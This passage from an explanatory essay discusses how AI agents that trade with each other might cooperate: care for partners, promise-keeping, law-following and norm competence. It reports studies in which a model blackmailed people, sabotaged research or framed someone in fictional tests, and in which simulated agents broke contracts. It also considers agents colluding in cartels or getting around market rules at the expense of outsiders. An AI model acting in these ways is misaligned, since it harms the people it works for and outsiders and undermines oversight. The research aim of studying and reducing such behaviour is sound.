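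People outside the deal face a different danger. The agents in the fishing game cared about the total catch of the five fishers, and nobody counted the interests of the people who buy the fish. Agents that care only about each other would make better cartel members and would be more eager to pursue the joint project that raises A and B's total from 2 to 6 but leaves people downstream worse off by 5.

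Including the people downstream in W helps only if λ is high. With the project, A earns 3 and society's total is 1. Without it, A earns 1 and the total is 2. A therefore turns the project down only if λ is above 2, although a λ of 1/3 was enough to keep A working hard for B. A weight high enough to make an agent cooperate with its partner may be too low to stop it from harming other people.

### Keeping promises without caring

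Agents may be able to cooperate without caring about each other if they are disposed to keep their word. As the example of resolute choice showed, this disposition can benefit them if partners recognise it. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) for a conditional version, in which "constrained maximisers" keep agreements only with others disposed to do the same. Gauthier assumed only that people can judge each other's characters better than by guessing. The calculation for conditional cooperators shows how accurate their judgement has to be.

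Agents that keep their promises can benefit from a term even if no enforcer could apply it. For example, the escrow service cannot enforce a clause that requires B to check its figures, but B will check them if it keeps its promises. B needs no particular value of λ to do this, and its principal can see in advance what B has committed to.

The default agents' behaviour under unenforced contracts looks more like promise-keeping than concern for one another's welfare. But it isn't dependable, because agents in ContractSim often broke contracts unless the prompt discouraged it. A disposition to keep contracts that can be produced by one sentence in a prompt may be just as easy to remove.

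Promise-keeping also covers only what the agents have promised. If the transport contract says nothing about rail days, B can keep its word and still take the road. An agent that keeps its promises might also honour a price-fixing agreement.

### Following the law

Law-following agents would refuse to join an illegal cartel. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed in the Fordham Law Review in 2025 that developers design AI agents to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the proposal as saying that an agent should refuse an illegal act even if the act would serve its principal.

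O'Keefe and colleagues base their argument on the law that governs human agents. An employee who commits fraud on an employer's orders is still responsible for it. Agency law assumes that agents have their own duty to obey the law, which helps prevent principals from profiting at the expense of others. An agent that refuses illegal acts also protects outsiders when fines would have no effect on it or its principal.

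But such an agent might not be a very reliable partner. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the legal duty to keep a contract as a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't. An agent with this view could break any contract if its principal was willing to pay the damages. The law also provides little basis for judging whether B checked its figures carefully enough if the contract doesn't mention checking.

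Laws written for people may miss harms that only AI agents can cause. Kolt and colleagues warn in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI systems. Large numbers of agents might learn to get around market manipulation rules designed for human traders. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to AI systems. Kolt and colleagues ask how developers could get agents to follow the spirit of the law as well as its letter.

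Principals may not choose law-following agents voluntarily. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe, but that society has not done so.

### Understanding local norms

An agent motivated by care, promise-keeping or respect for the law still has to work out what a situation requires. An agent that wants to help its partner may not know whether the partner would prefer a late delivery or an incomplete one. An agent that keeps its promises has to decide what a vague promise covers. An agent that could consult the norms around it, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose, would answer both questions better.

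In the hidden-effort example, an agent with this competence would know that a buyer of market analysis expects the figures to be checked, whether or not the contract says so. It could also tell when it had done enough. Agents that only maximised the total payoff would have to work this out from everyone's individual payoffs, which they seldom know.

But an agent can understand a norm without wanting to follow it. A selfish agent could use that understanding to work out which violations a community would overlook. Norms can also be unfair to outsiders, as when the firms in an industry regard undercutting each other as bad manners. Norm competence makes the other dispositions more useful but can't replace them.

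### Whether trained dispositions carry over

Developers would have to train these dispositions in some situations and rely on them in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4. They used fictional scenarios to test whether the model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average.

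The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios, which lowered the rate of bad behaviour only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. But training directly on situations like the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate audits.

Another set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked better. Although the AI itself faced no temptation in these examples, training on them reduced misbehaviour in the original scenarios as much as training on a set of direct examples 28 times as large. The model also did better in a broader assessment. In a further experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs behaving admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

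These results suggest that a developer who wants agents to keep agreements should teach them why agreements matter, and not just show them thousands of examples of kept contracts. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on examples alone. It found that two models given the same fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which description of a model's intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. Two agents might therefore behave alike in training but differ when they meet a new kind of contract.

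Kutasov and colleagues report some worrying findings for agents that trade. Earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, and it didn't prepare the models well for acting on their own. The model also behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, and a firm that deploys a model as its purchasing agent may well give it a new name and role.

Researchers still disagree about how widely such training generalises. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI systems to develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character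 often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true because Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers can already measure.

Researchers can measure whether an agent keeps a contract in a simulation, so they could also train agents to keep contracts. They would then need to test those agents with unfamiliar partners, goods and sums of money, since changing the story was enough to change how Claude Opus 5 behaved in ContractSim.
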